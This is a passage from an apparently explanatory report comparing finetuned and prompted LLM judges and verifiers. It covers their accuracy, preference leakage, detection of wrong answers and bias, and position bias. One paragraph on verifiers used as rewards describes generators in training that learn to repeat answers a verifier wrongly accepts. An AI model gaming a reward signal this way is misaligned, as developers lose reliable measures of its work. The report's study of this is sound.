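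Most of the improvement came from supervised finetuning, which raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 72.3% to 83.8%. Reinforcement learning added another 3.8 points. Training on verdicts alone gave 76.3%, and adding one model's explanations gave 77.6%, so the discussions helped more than explanations from a single model.

Reinforcement learning helped only with carefully chosen rewards. Qian and colleagues used four rewards, for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. The verdict reward gave partial credit, for example 0.7 when the final verdict was wrong but most of the simulated graders had been right just before it. The judge learned the format within about 50 steps, after which the format reward had little further effect, so the team shifted weight during training towards rewards that were still below target. With standard GRPO and fixed weights, accuracy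 on RewardBench fell from 89.5% after supervised finetuning to 87.5%.

### Testing on held-out data

Developers should keep some whole questions out of the training set, as well as individual answers. If the Australia question appears in both the training and test sets, the judge can pass because it memorized "Canberra", even if the test answers are new. Singh and colleagues built separate test sets for seen and unseen questions to measure this effect.

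A judge's test results also depend on where the test labels come from. Prometheus was tested on answers that GPT-4 had written to deserve particular scores. Its scores had a correlation of 0.860 with the intended ones, compared with 0.743 for the scores GPT-4 gave as a judge. But Prometheus had trained on 100,000 examples made the same way, so this doesn't show that it is the better judge. When the task was to match GPT-4's scores for real chatbots' answers to a set of 80 questions, Prometheus's correlation was 0.466, still well above its base model's 0.211.

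Human labels make a fairer test, but the prompted model used for comparison can improve. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, Zhu and colleagues reported 75.2% agreement for JudgeLM-33B and 66.5% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues later tested a newer version of GPT-4 on the same set and found 75.8% agreement.

### What a judge inherits from its teacher

A judge can avoid a fault of its teacher if its developers know how to correct the training examples for it. JudgeLM-33B gave the same verdict on 91.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4, its teacher. Order bias is easy to correct because developers know how the verdict should change when two answers are swapped. A teacher's bias toward a particular style is harder to remove because nobody knows which verdicts it changed.

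These preferences can distort results when the judge is related to the model that generated the graded model's training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting inflation of the graded model's score "preference leakage". The judge and the data generator may be the same model, two members of the same family (such as two versions of GPT), or a model and another trained on its output.

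To measure this, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They finetuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these "students" against each other. WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and AVG(i) is the average of the win rates that the two judges in a comparison give to that student. The leakage score is

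PLS = ½ [ (WR(i,i) − AVG(i)) / AVG(i) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j)) / AVG(j) ]

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge's student 40%. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges. The 60% from its own judge is a fifth higher than that average, so the leakage score is 20%.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students showed the same pattern. Both pairs with substantial leakage include Gemini, so the effect may depend heavily on which models are involved. A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair, because if both favoured the same student, their biases would cancel out in the formula.

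In further tests with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students, the score was still 19 to 22% when the training answers came from a model that had itself learned from the judge. It was 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model from the same family, and 2.8% when it was a more distant one. Students that copied a model's answers showed the full 23.6%, but those that learned from its preferences between answers, through DPO, showed only 5.2%.

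Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later run with Qwen students, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, although a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, prompting GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set of examples reduced the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

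All the judges in these experiments were prompted. The definition also covers a finetuned judge that learned from the same model as the generator it grades, as when JudgeLM grades a chatbot that also learned from GPT-4, but Li and colleagues did not test that case. The risk should be low for the Australia judge, because the known answer determines its verdicts, and questions with definite answers showed the least leakage. The risk is higher for a judge of writing quality. A team training one could use human verdicts, or choose a teacher unrelated to the generators if that teacher's terms of use allow it.

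## Can a finetuned judge detect incorrect answers?

Finetuned judges detect incorrect answers well when they have access to the right answer, but much less well when they have to derive it. GPT-judge, which Lin and colleagues trained in 2021 for the TruthfulQA benchmark, had the right answers in its training data.

### The TruthfulQA judge

GPT-judge is a finetuned version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. For its training data, Lin and colleagues wrote about 6,900 true and false reference answers and hand-labelled another 15,500 answers from language models.

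The judge's reported accuracy of 90 to 96% comes from training it on answers from all but one family of models and testing it on the remaining family. On answers from the largest GPT-3, the judge agreed with 96.2% of the human labels. Labelling every answer false would have scored 79.6%, because GPT-3 was wrong so often. BLEURT, a standard measure of text similarity, scored 90.8% by checking whether an answer was closer to a true reference answer or a false one. The judge's advantage over BLEURT was much larger on the smallest GPT-3, where the judge scored 90.2% and BLEURT scored 64.3%.

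Accuracy varied more than the headline result suggests. It fell to 79.8% when a prompt led GPT-3 to write longer answers, because the judge tended to reject answers that were hedged, indirect or several sentences long. For example, it marked as false a reply that included a joke about the Loch Ness Monster before naming the Atlantic salmon as the largest animal in the loch. Such errors partly cancel out when the results are totalled. The judge rated 20.6% of the largest GPT-3's answers as true, and people rated 20.4% as true. For the longer answers, the figures were 40.5% and 35.7%.

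Every question in these tests was also in the training data. Lin and colleagues did this deliberately, since the judge would only grade answers to the same 817 questions. But a judge trained on true and false answers to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" can grade a new answer largely by matching it to those. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence that it could detect a false statement on another subject.

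GPT-judge also depended on a model that OpenAI controlled. By 8 February 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn that model, a version of GPT-3 called Curie, and nobody could run the judge any more. AllenAI, a research institute, trained two replacements from the open-weight model LLaMA-2 7B. One grades whether an answer is truthful, and the other, *truthfulqa-info-judge-llama2-7B*, grades whether it is informative. AllenAI intends them only for TruthfulQA and warns that they may fail on new questions.

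The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA needs no judge, but in its older form a model could sometimes find the right answer by picking the odd one out. To fix this, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which gives a model one true and one false answer to choose from.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

Detecting incorrect answers is easiest when the judge has a reference answer. The judge still has to find the final answer in a long response and decide whether it is equivalent to the reference. Many teams use rules for this. Math-Verify, a popular free program, extracts the final answer and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the reference. It handles numerical answers fairly well but does badly on answers written in words.

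In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) finetuned verifiers of several sizes on 43,204 responses to maths, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using different prompts. People then checked the harder maths problems and any response on which the two labels disagreed. To stop the verifiers from relying on one answer format, the team added altered copies of the examples, with option letters changed to numerals or formulas rewritten in equivalent forms.

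On 6,122 more responses from the same sources, all checked by people, Math-Verify was right 65.9% of the time and GPT-4o 96.4%. The smallest xVerify, with half a billion parameters, scored 96.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter version scored 97.5%. xVerify's lead over GPT-4o almost disappeared on 6,468 responses to questions from seven unfamiliar test sets, where GPT-4o scored 96.2%, the smallest xVerify 95.5% and the best xVerify 96.7%.

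Older finetuned judges did far worse on the first test. Auto-J-13B scored 68.1%, JudgeLM-33B 51.8% and PandaLM 13.7%. Their developers trained them to rate or compare answers, which prepared them poorly to decide whether a single answer is correct. PandaLM's score is so far below 50% that it probably failed to return a usable verdict on most responses.

*CompassVerifier* reports a larger advantage for finetuning, partly because of how its developers chose the test. They started with over 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed. A remaining response went into the training pool if DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict on it under several prompts. People labelled the rest, and most of the valuable cases went into the test, VerifierBench. The test therefore consists largely of responses on which prompted models had disagreed or contradicted themselves.

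On VerifierBench, Qwen2.5-7B was right 57.9% of the time with a prompt, which is worse than rejecting every answer. The finetuned verifier of the same size scored 87.5% and the 32B version scored 90.8%, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1. Training examples aimed at known weaknesses accounted for 3.5 points of the 7B verifier's score. Some of these contained equivalent formulas, and others came from an analysis of 5,000 examples that experts had checked by hand. One common mistake was to accept any formula equal to the reference, even when the question asked for a simplified expression. For example, if the task is to simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1), a judge should reject an answer that just repeats it.

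*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a test built by a separate team, gives a fairer comparison. It has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, for 2,000 items in total. A harder set contains 1,000 responses on which five strong open models had split three to two. At least two people labelled every item. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The rows for GPT-5.4-Mini and CoSineVerifier, a finetuned verifier that can run calculations, come from *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026).

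| Grader | Type | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rules | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted, reasoning | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Prompted | 96.3 | 90.3 |
| xVerify-8B | Finetuned | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | Finetuned | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Finetuned | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | Finetuned, with tools | 96.6 | 91.9 |

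GPT-4o was slightly better than CompassVerifier-32B on the ordinary set but worse on the hard set. In the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a judge that rejected every response would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, which is barely better. CompassVerifier-3B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o.

Newer prompted models have closed most of that gap. Zhao and colleagues compared verifiers on four tests, including both of these and VerifierBench. GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 91.0% with the tests' own prompts, ahead of CompassVerifier-32B at 89.4%. On the three tests that have results for CoSineVerifier, it averaged 92.7%, against 91.1% for GPT-5.4-Mini. A small finetuned verifier with the right tools can therefore still beat a prompted model, though teams could prompt much stronger models than GPT-5.4-Mini.

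AutoVerifier improves on GPT-5.4-Mini without finetuning it. Zhao and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped its recurring errors. For some of these groups, they built small programs that can accept an answer, reject it or pass it on to the model. They kept a program only if it introduced no new errors on those examples. Rewriting the prompt raised the average across the four tests by only 0.3 points, but adding the programs raised it to 93.1%.

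Some of the remaining errors have no clear solution because the verdict depends on what the question's author would accept. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. A marker should accept 1 + 3.14 in place of 1 + π in an applied problem that expects rounding, but not in a problem that requires an exact answer. A finetuned judge learns whichever convention its training labels followed.

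A verifier that scores well on a fixed test may still do badly as a source of rewards in training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check, while rules may be enough for numerical competition problems. In the *CompassVerifier* experiments, models trained with that verifier as the reward improved more than those trained with Math-Verify. But a generator in training produces huge numbers of answers and learns to repeat any that the verifier wrongly accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed tests but easier to exploit in this way. Verifiers that output only a classification held up much better than those that write text.

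### Checking a claim against a document

A judge can also check a summary against the original article, or a chatbot's reply against a company's help pages. Nobody has to write a reference answer for this, but the judge has to find the relevant passages and may have to combine several of them. This method tests only whether the document supports the claim, so a false claim can pass if the document is wrong.

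Tang, Laban and Durrett finetuned a small model for this task in *MiniCheck* (2024). They needed training examples with subtle errors, so they had GPT-4 break claims into separate facts and write documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences combined. Deleting one of the two sentences left a document that looked relevant but no longer supported the claim. Their best model, with 770 million parameters, roughly matched GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims from earlier datasets. Both scored about 75%, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. A later version with 7 billion parameters reached about 77%.

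Feedback on a student's program is harder to judge, because the judge can see the program but has to reason about what it does. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each program, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14, given the program, the assignment and the test cases. All 14 were prompted judges, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

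People labelled about 6,000 feedback comments from six of the models. Labelling the comments from five of the six took an estimated 200 hours. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid because they gave wrong advice or mentioned code that was not in the program. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones.

This failure is hard to see in overall accuracy. Suppose a judge with those rates grades 1,000 comments, of which 925 are valid and 75 invalid. It accepts 888 of the valid comments and catches 19 of the invalid ones, for an accuracy of 90.7%. Accepting every comment would give 92.5%. The judge misses 56 of the 75 invalid comments, but it accepts 94.4% of comments overall, so the model that wrote them looks only slightly better than it is.

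Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. At those rates it would flag about 190 of the 1,000 comments, and about 150 of those would be valid. A teacher using it to filter feedback would spend most of the checking time on valid comments.

Using more judges helped little because they had the same tendency. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A rule that rejected any comment at least four judges objected to caught 30.9%, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues got better estimates of each model's overall quality by correcting for the judges' error rates, but the correction does not identify which comments are invalid.

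The study did not test a finetuned judge, so we don't know whether training would have helped. It does show that a judge trained on randomly chosen comments could score well by learning to accept everything. Developers would have to collect extra wrong answers for the training data and report separately how many wrong answers the judge catches. The problem also occurs outside programming feedback. Yan and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers even with a reference, which is why wrong answers make up most of their hard set.

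### Grading with neither

JudgeBench tests judges that are given only a question and two answers. Tan and colleagues took difficult questions with known answers from existing tests and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When it got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, they paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Both came from the same model, so a judge could not use style to identify the correct response. GPT-4o-mini rechecked the labels so that a correct answer in an unusual format would not count as wrong. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 coding.

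The scores essentially measure consistent accuracy, which requires a judge to give the right verdict whichever answer comes first. A judge that guesses at random each time would score about 25%, so a score below 50% doesn't mean a judge prefers wrong answers.

| Judge | Type | Score on JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | Finetuned | 13.1 |
| JudgeLM-33B | Finetuned | 35.7 |
| Auto-J | Finetuned | 36.6 |
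| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 40.9 |
| Skywork judge, from Llama-3.1-8B | Finetuned | 53.4 |
| Skywork reward model, from Llama-3.1-8B | Finetuned, score only | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompted | 52.3 |
| Skywork judge, from Llama-3.1-70B | Finetuned | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted, reasoning | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted, reasoning | 80.9 |

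The early finetuned judges did badly, as they had on xVerify's test. Tan and colleagues suggest that the preference data used to train such judges contained too few difficult examples to improve their reasoning. Finetuning did help Skywork's newer judges, raising the 8B model's score by about 12 points and the 70B model's by 5.

The Skywork reward model scored higher still, at 62.3%, but part of its lead comes from the scoring method. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its preference doesn't depend on their order, and guessing would score 50%, compared with 25% for a pairwise judge. Its score is therefore less impressive than the same score from a pairwise judge.

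General models trained to reason beat every finetuned judge in the test by a wide margin, though they had no training specifically for grading. Longer reasoning helped, raising o3-mini's score from 70.6% at low effort to 80.9% at high effort. These results date from early 2025, and both prompted and finetuned judges have improved since. For example, the decision model JEV does about as well as DeepSeek-R1 did, without writing out any reasoning.

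### Does a judge have to be able to solve the problem?

A judge that cannot work out the answer itself may be unable to tell a correct response from a convincing mistake. On this view, a small finetuned judge could never reliably grade a stronger model. The opposing view is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Factoring 221 takes some work, but anyone can check that 13 × 17 = 221.

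Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs of answers. The overall scores on the two tasks were close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-405B were 57.7% and 56.9%, and those for GPT-4o were 54.6% and 56.6%. GPT-4o's solving rate was likely to be near the middle of the range anyway, because the test contains only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

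GPT-4o scored 50.9% when asked simply for a preference and 56.6% when told to write its own answer first, which provides some further support for the argument.

Models also had particular trouble detecting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well repeat it while grading. This is a reason to choose a judge unrelated to the generator, even if it is no stronger overall.

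The overall scores are close, but there are large differences between subjects. The table shows the percentage of maths and coding questions that three of the models solved, and the percentage of pairs they judged correctly.

| Model | Maths, solved | Maths, judged | Coding, solved | Coding, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
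| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

In maths, all three models were better at judging than at solving, perhaps because noticing a wrong step is easier than finding a right one. Guessing also helps a judge more than a solver, so the real advantage is smaller than it looks. In coding, the models were worse at judging than at solving. Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but chose the right program only 64.3% of the time. A judge that can write a correct program may still be unable to tell which of two quite different programs works without running them, which these judges could not do. There were only 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs, but the differences are mostly large and go in the same direction for all three models in each subject.

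In the Singapore study, Jain and colleagues also found that a model can be good at generating text but poor at judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote excellent feedback but missed nearly half of the invalid comments.

Results from small reward models suggest that a judge does not strictly need to be able to solve a problem to detect incorrect answers to it. GRM-Gemma-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters, scored 59.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-4o. It probably could not have solved as many of the problems as GPT-4o, though nobody tested this. Finetuning may have taught it to recognise signs of a faulty answer without working through the problem. But 59.4% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model would be of little use for catching individual errors.

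A judge that has a reference answer mostly does not need to solve the question itself. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) prompted 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters, none of them trained as judges, to grade answers against references. Each model gave 64,824 verdicts on questions from eight tests of maths, science and general reasoning. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was right 89.6% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B was right 84.1% of the time when giving quick verdicts.

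Those scores partly reflect how many of the answers were correct. On GSM8K, one of the maths tests, the two generators solved about 95% and 82% of the problems, so accepting every answer would score about 89%. On maths, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better when limited to a verdict of ten tokens than when allowed to reason at length, which makes sense if the task is mainly to compare two numbers. Reasoning helped more often on questions about everyday situations, where a judge has to understand the options as well as match them.

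Laddha and colleagues also had the judges rate 80 conversations from 1 to 5 without reference answers, and compared the ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first. The ratings covered overall quality as well as correctness, so this is only indirect evidence, but it fits the JudgeBench results.

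## Can a finetuned judge detect bias without adding its own?

Finetuned judges can detect the kinds of bias their training labels cover, but often miss others. Bias in a judge's own verdicts is a separate problem. A judge that always prefers the first of two answers might still be good at spotting a racial stereotype in a single answer.

### Social bias and political slant

Social bias is content that demeans or stereotypes people because of a group they belong to. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the judge answer yes or no separately on whether a text targets people for their gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status or physical appearance. A text can target people for more than one of these. Just mentioning a group doesn't count. One example, which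 complains that people see every black person as a criminal, is labeled "unbiased" because it objects to the stereotype.

A judge can grade political slant on a scale. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives human raters a scale from −3 for extreme left to +3 for extreme right. But when a user asks for an essay in favour of a carbon tax, the essay's slant is evidence of bias only if the same model writes a weaker essay when asked to argue against the tax. Some graders therefore read the responses to two mirrored requests and decide whether the model helped both sides equally.

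Another way to detect bias is to ask the public. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Asking users measures how they perceive an answer, which may differ from how evenly it treats the two sides.

### Agreement between human raters

Bias has no equivalent of the reference answer that settles most disputes about facts, so labels depend on conventions. Majumdar and colleagues combined twelve existing datasets and found that one labelled prejudice against Arabs as racial and another as religious. They labelled all such cases as racial, and prejudice against Jews as both racial and religious. A judge trained on only one of the two conflicting datasets would have learned its convention and scored lower on the other's test.

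Researchers often report agreement between raters as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters each use two labels equally often and agree on 80% of items, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.60. A judge that always agreed with one rater would match the other on only 80% of items.

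*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 for subjective judgments of generated text. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa at the top of that range, 0.60, between two people who rated the political stance of English passages. By contrast, the SimpleQA team almost never disagreed with its judge's factual grades.

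Averaging several raters removes some of the noise. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, three people rated 100 responses, and their average ratings correlated at 0.626 with the average scores of three prompted judges. This was a hard test because the responses came from the condition where the judges agreed with each other least. The judges' average scores broadly tracked the human ratings but could still be far off on a single response.

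### Trained detectors

Majumdar and colleagues compared small finetuned models with large prompted ones on 46,781 English texts containing stereotypes, assumptions about gender and occupation, or hateful language. About 70% of the texts were biased. The prompted models had 8 to 72 billion parameters and received a written policy and, in some tests, similar labelled examples. The finetuned models were versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Each had nine outputs, one per question.

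Some characteristics were much rarer than others in the data, with physical appearance the rarest. The training loss can compensate for this:

L = −(1/9N) Σᵢ Σₘ wᵢ [ αₘ Yᵢₘ log pᵢₘ + (1 − Yᵢₘ) log(1 − pᵢₘ) ]

N is the number of texts. Yᵢₘ is 1 if text i targets characteristic m and 0 otherwise, and pᵢₘ is the model's probability for "yes". The weight αₘ increases the loss for missing a rare characteristic, and wᵢ corrects for the imbalance between biased and unbiased texts. Suppose a text mocks someone's body weight and the model assigns a 20% probability that it targets physical appearance. With both weights set to 1, this error adds 1.61 to the sum. If αₘ is 5 instead, it adds 8.05.

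The small finetuned models detected bias well enough for Majumdar and colleagues to recommend the approach for screening very large collections of text. Accuracy still varied between groups, and the models were weak on texts that targeted several characteristics at once. The finetuned models had an advantage because the test texts came from the same twelve datasets as the training texts. Majumdar and colleagues removed 3,657 near-duplicates, but the training and test texts still shared the same labelling conventions.

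Majumdar and colleagues also tried Llama Guard 3, a detector trained to enforce a safety policy, and found that such models miss subtle social bias.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, tested four harm detectors on a wider range of content: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. They compared these detectors with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model similar in size to most of them, using a simple prompt. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of harmful answers that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

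On average, every trained detector did worse than the prompted Qwen model, and ShieldGemma performed close to random guessing. But the average included categories the detectors weren't trained on, such as answers that could damage a company's reputation. Granite Guardian beat Qwen in four of the six categories it was built for. Each category had only 34 to 113 examples, all labelled by one person, so the results for individual categories are uncertain.

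Prompted judges sometimes refuse to grade harmful content. Llama 3.3 70B did this occasionally, and Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked the inputs. A detector that outputs only a label can't refuse, and a team that runs it on its own hardware doesn't depend on a provider's filter.

Amayuelas and colleagues trained a detector of political slant without any human labels. They asked 11 models to write passages for, against and neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, topic and language, they trained a small classifier to separate ten passages for the topic from ten against it, then used it to place the ten neutral passages between the two sides. They did not finetune a judge, because they left the language models that converted the passages to numbers unchanged. But their method shows how easily a team can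 label passages when it knows which side each was supposed to take.

The classifiers were unreliable on single passages. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.37 with each human rater's scores, compared with 0.64 between human raters. When Amayuelas and colleagues averaged the scores by topic, the correlation rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. The method is therefore better for comparing topics or languages than for flagging individual answers.

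### The graders that Anthropic and OpenAI used

In late 2025 both companies published evaluations of political bias, and both used prompted judges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded from five political perspectives. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, which received detailed instructions and scored each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five things:

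- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI checked the scores against reference responses written to be objective, and even these did not score zero. It gave no figure for agreement between the grader and people. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models evaluated, so the results could include some bias in its own favour.

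Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checked whether each response refused the request or acknowledged opposing views. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time.

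These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most pairs were even-handed. The six models that Anthropic tested scored about 90% on average. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree on 82% of pairs. Agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of about 0.56, similar to that of the two people who rated English passages.

The graders also applied the instructions differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the biggest gap between them was on Llama 4's responses. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one response was polite but never did what the user had asked, or one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer.

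Amayuelas and colleagues applied a version of Anthropic's method to the passages from their 11 models. The share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judges, so the strictest judge rated about five times as many pairs uneven as the most lenient. But with all three judges, the uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, and the judges' grades agreed on which side the models favoured. Such judges are more useful for finding where a model is uneven than for measuring how uneven it is overall.

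Judges can also agree because they share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different parts of the political range it had found among models: Grok-4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. Their agreement was very high, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. But when the judges scored one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced response as a check, they did not rate the balanced response as perfectly neutral, and they penalised the right-leaning one strongly.

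*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, checks its judge for bias more directly. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and it graded no Anthropic models. The researchers repeated the grading with GLM-4.7, a model from another company, and hid the countries' names to see whether the judge was reacting to them. Neither check changed the results much, and the judge agreed reasonably well with human annotators.

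A finetuned political judge would need the same checks. If models like those in *PoliticsBench* labelled its training data, it would probably learn their shared bias, and if people did, it would learn the labellers' views. The definition of bias is also still changing. OpenAI repeatedly revised its definitions and guidelines while building its grader, and it made those changes by editing a prompt. With a finetuned judge, each revision could have required new labels.

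### Position, length and self-preference bias

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on the order of the answers. This is related to Llama-2's preference for the letter B, but concerns where an answer appears rather than its label. Researchers can count how often the answer shown first wins, as well as how many verdicts change after a swap. Yagubyan repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with GPT-4o-mini, and the first answer won most of the trials in 21 of them. With GPT-4.1-mini it did so in 17 of 29, which could be chance. The two measures can give different results, because a judge that picked answers at random would change its verdict on half the swaps without favouring either position.

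Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Researchers can test for it by padding an answer with repetition and checking whether the judge's verdict shifts in that answer's favour. This is a better test than measuring how often longer answers win, because a longer answer may win by containing more useful information.

A judge with self-preference bias rates its own answers, or those of closely related models, higher than they deserve. Researchers measure this bias by comparing the judge's scores with another judge's on the same answers, allowing for one judge scoring higher overall. Suppose a GPT judge gives GPT's answers 80 points on average and other models' answers 70, while a Claude judge gives them 72 and 68. The GPT judge scores GPT's answers 8 points higher than the Claude judge does, but it also scores the other answers 2 points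 higher, so about 6 points suggest self-preference. Some of those 6 points could come from the Claude judge underrating GPT's answers, which human ratings or a third judge would help check.

Judges do not always favour answers from related models. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), GPT-5-mini graded answers for social bias, and Claude 4 Sonnet regraded all the answers to questions about sex. The two judges' grades differed slightly, in both directions, and GPT-5-mini did not systematically favour answers from GPT-5.

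### Does finetuning reduce these biases?

The clearest evidence concerns position. Sage, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measures a judge's consistency without any correct labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question, and the judge sees every pair in both orders. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict:

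IPI = (1/15) Σ 1[ yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ ]

Here yᵢⱼ is the verdict when answer i comes first: 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j and 0 for a tie. The sum covers the 15 pairs, and each conflict adds 1. The score includes random changes as well as position bias. In the easy version the answers come from six models of very different ability, while in the hard version Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows IPI scores, where lower is better, and lists some trained judges below the general model each started from.

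| Judge | Type | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | General | 0.530 | 0.687 |
| M-Prometheus-3B | Finetuned from Qwen2.5-3B | 0.245 | 0.490 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Finetuned from Qwen2.5-3B | 0.515 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 0.429 | 0.815 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Finetuned from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 0.528 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Finetuned from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 0.221 | 0.573 |
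| Skywork-Critic-8B | Finetuned from Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 | 0.440 |
| Qwen3-4B | General, newer | 0.126 | 0.388 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 0.072 | 0.250 |

Finetuning usually helped. M-Prometheus-3B, finetuned on 480,000 examples in several languages, was less than half as inconsistent as its base model on the easy set. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, which became worse on the hard set, especially on factual questions. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small model learned flaws in its training data that the 7B version could handle, but they did not test this directly.

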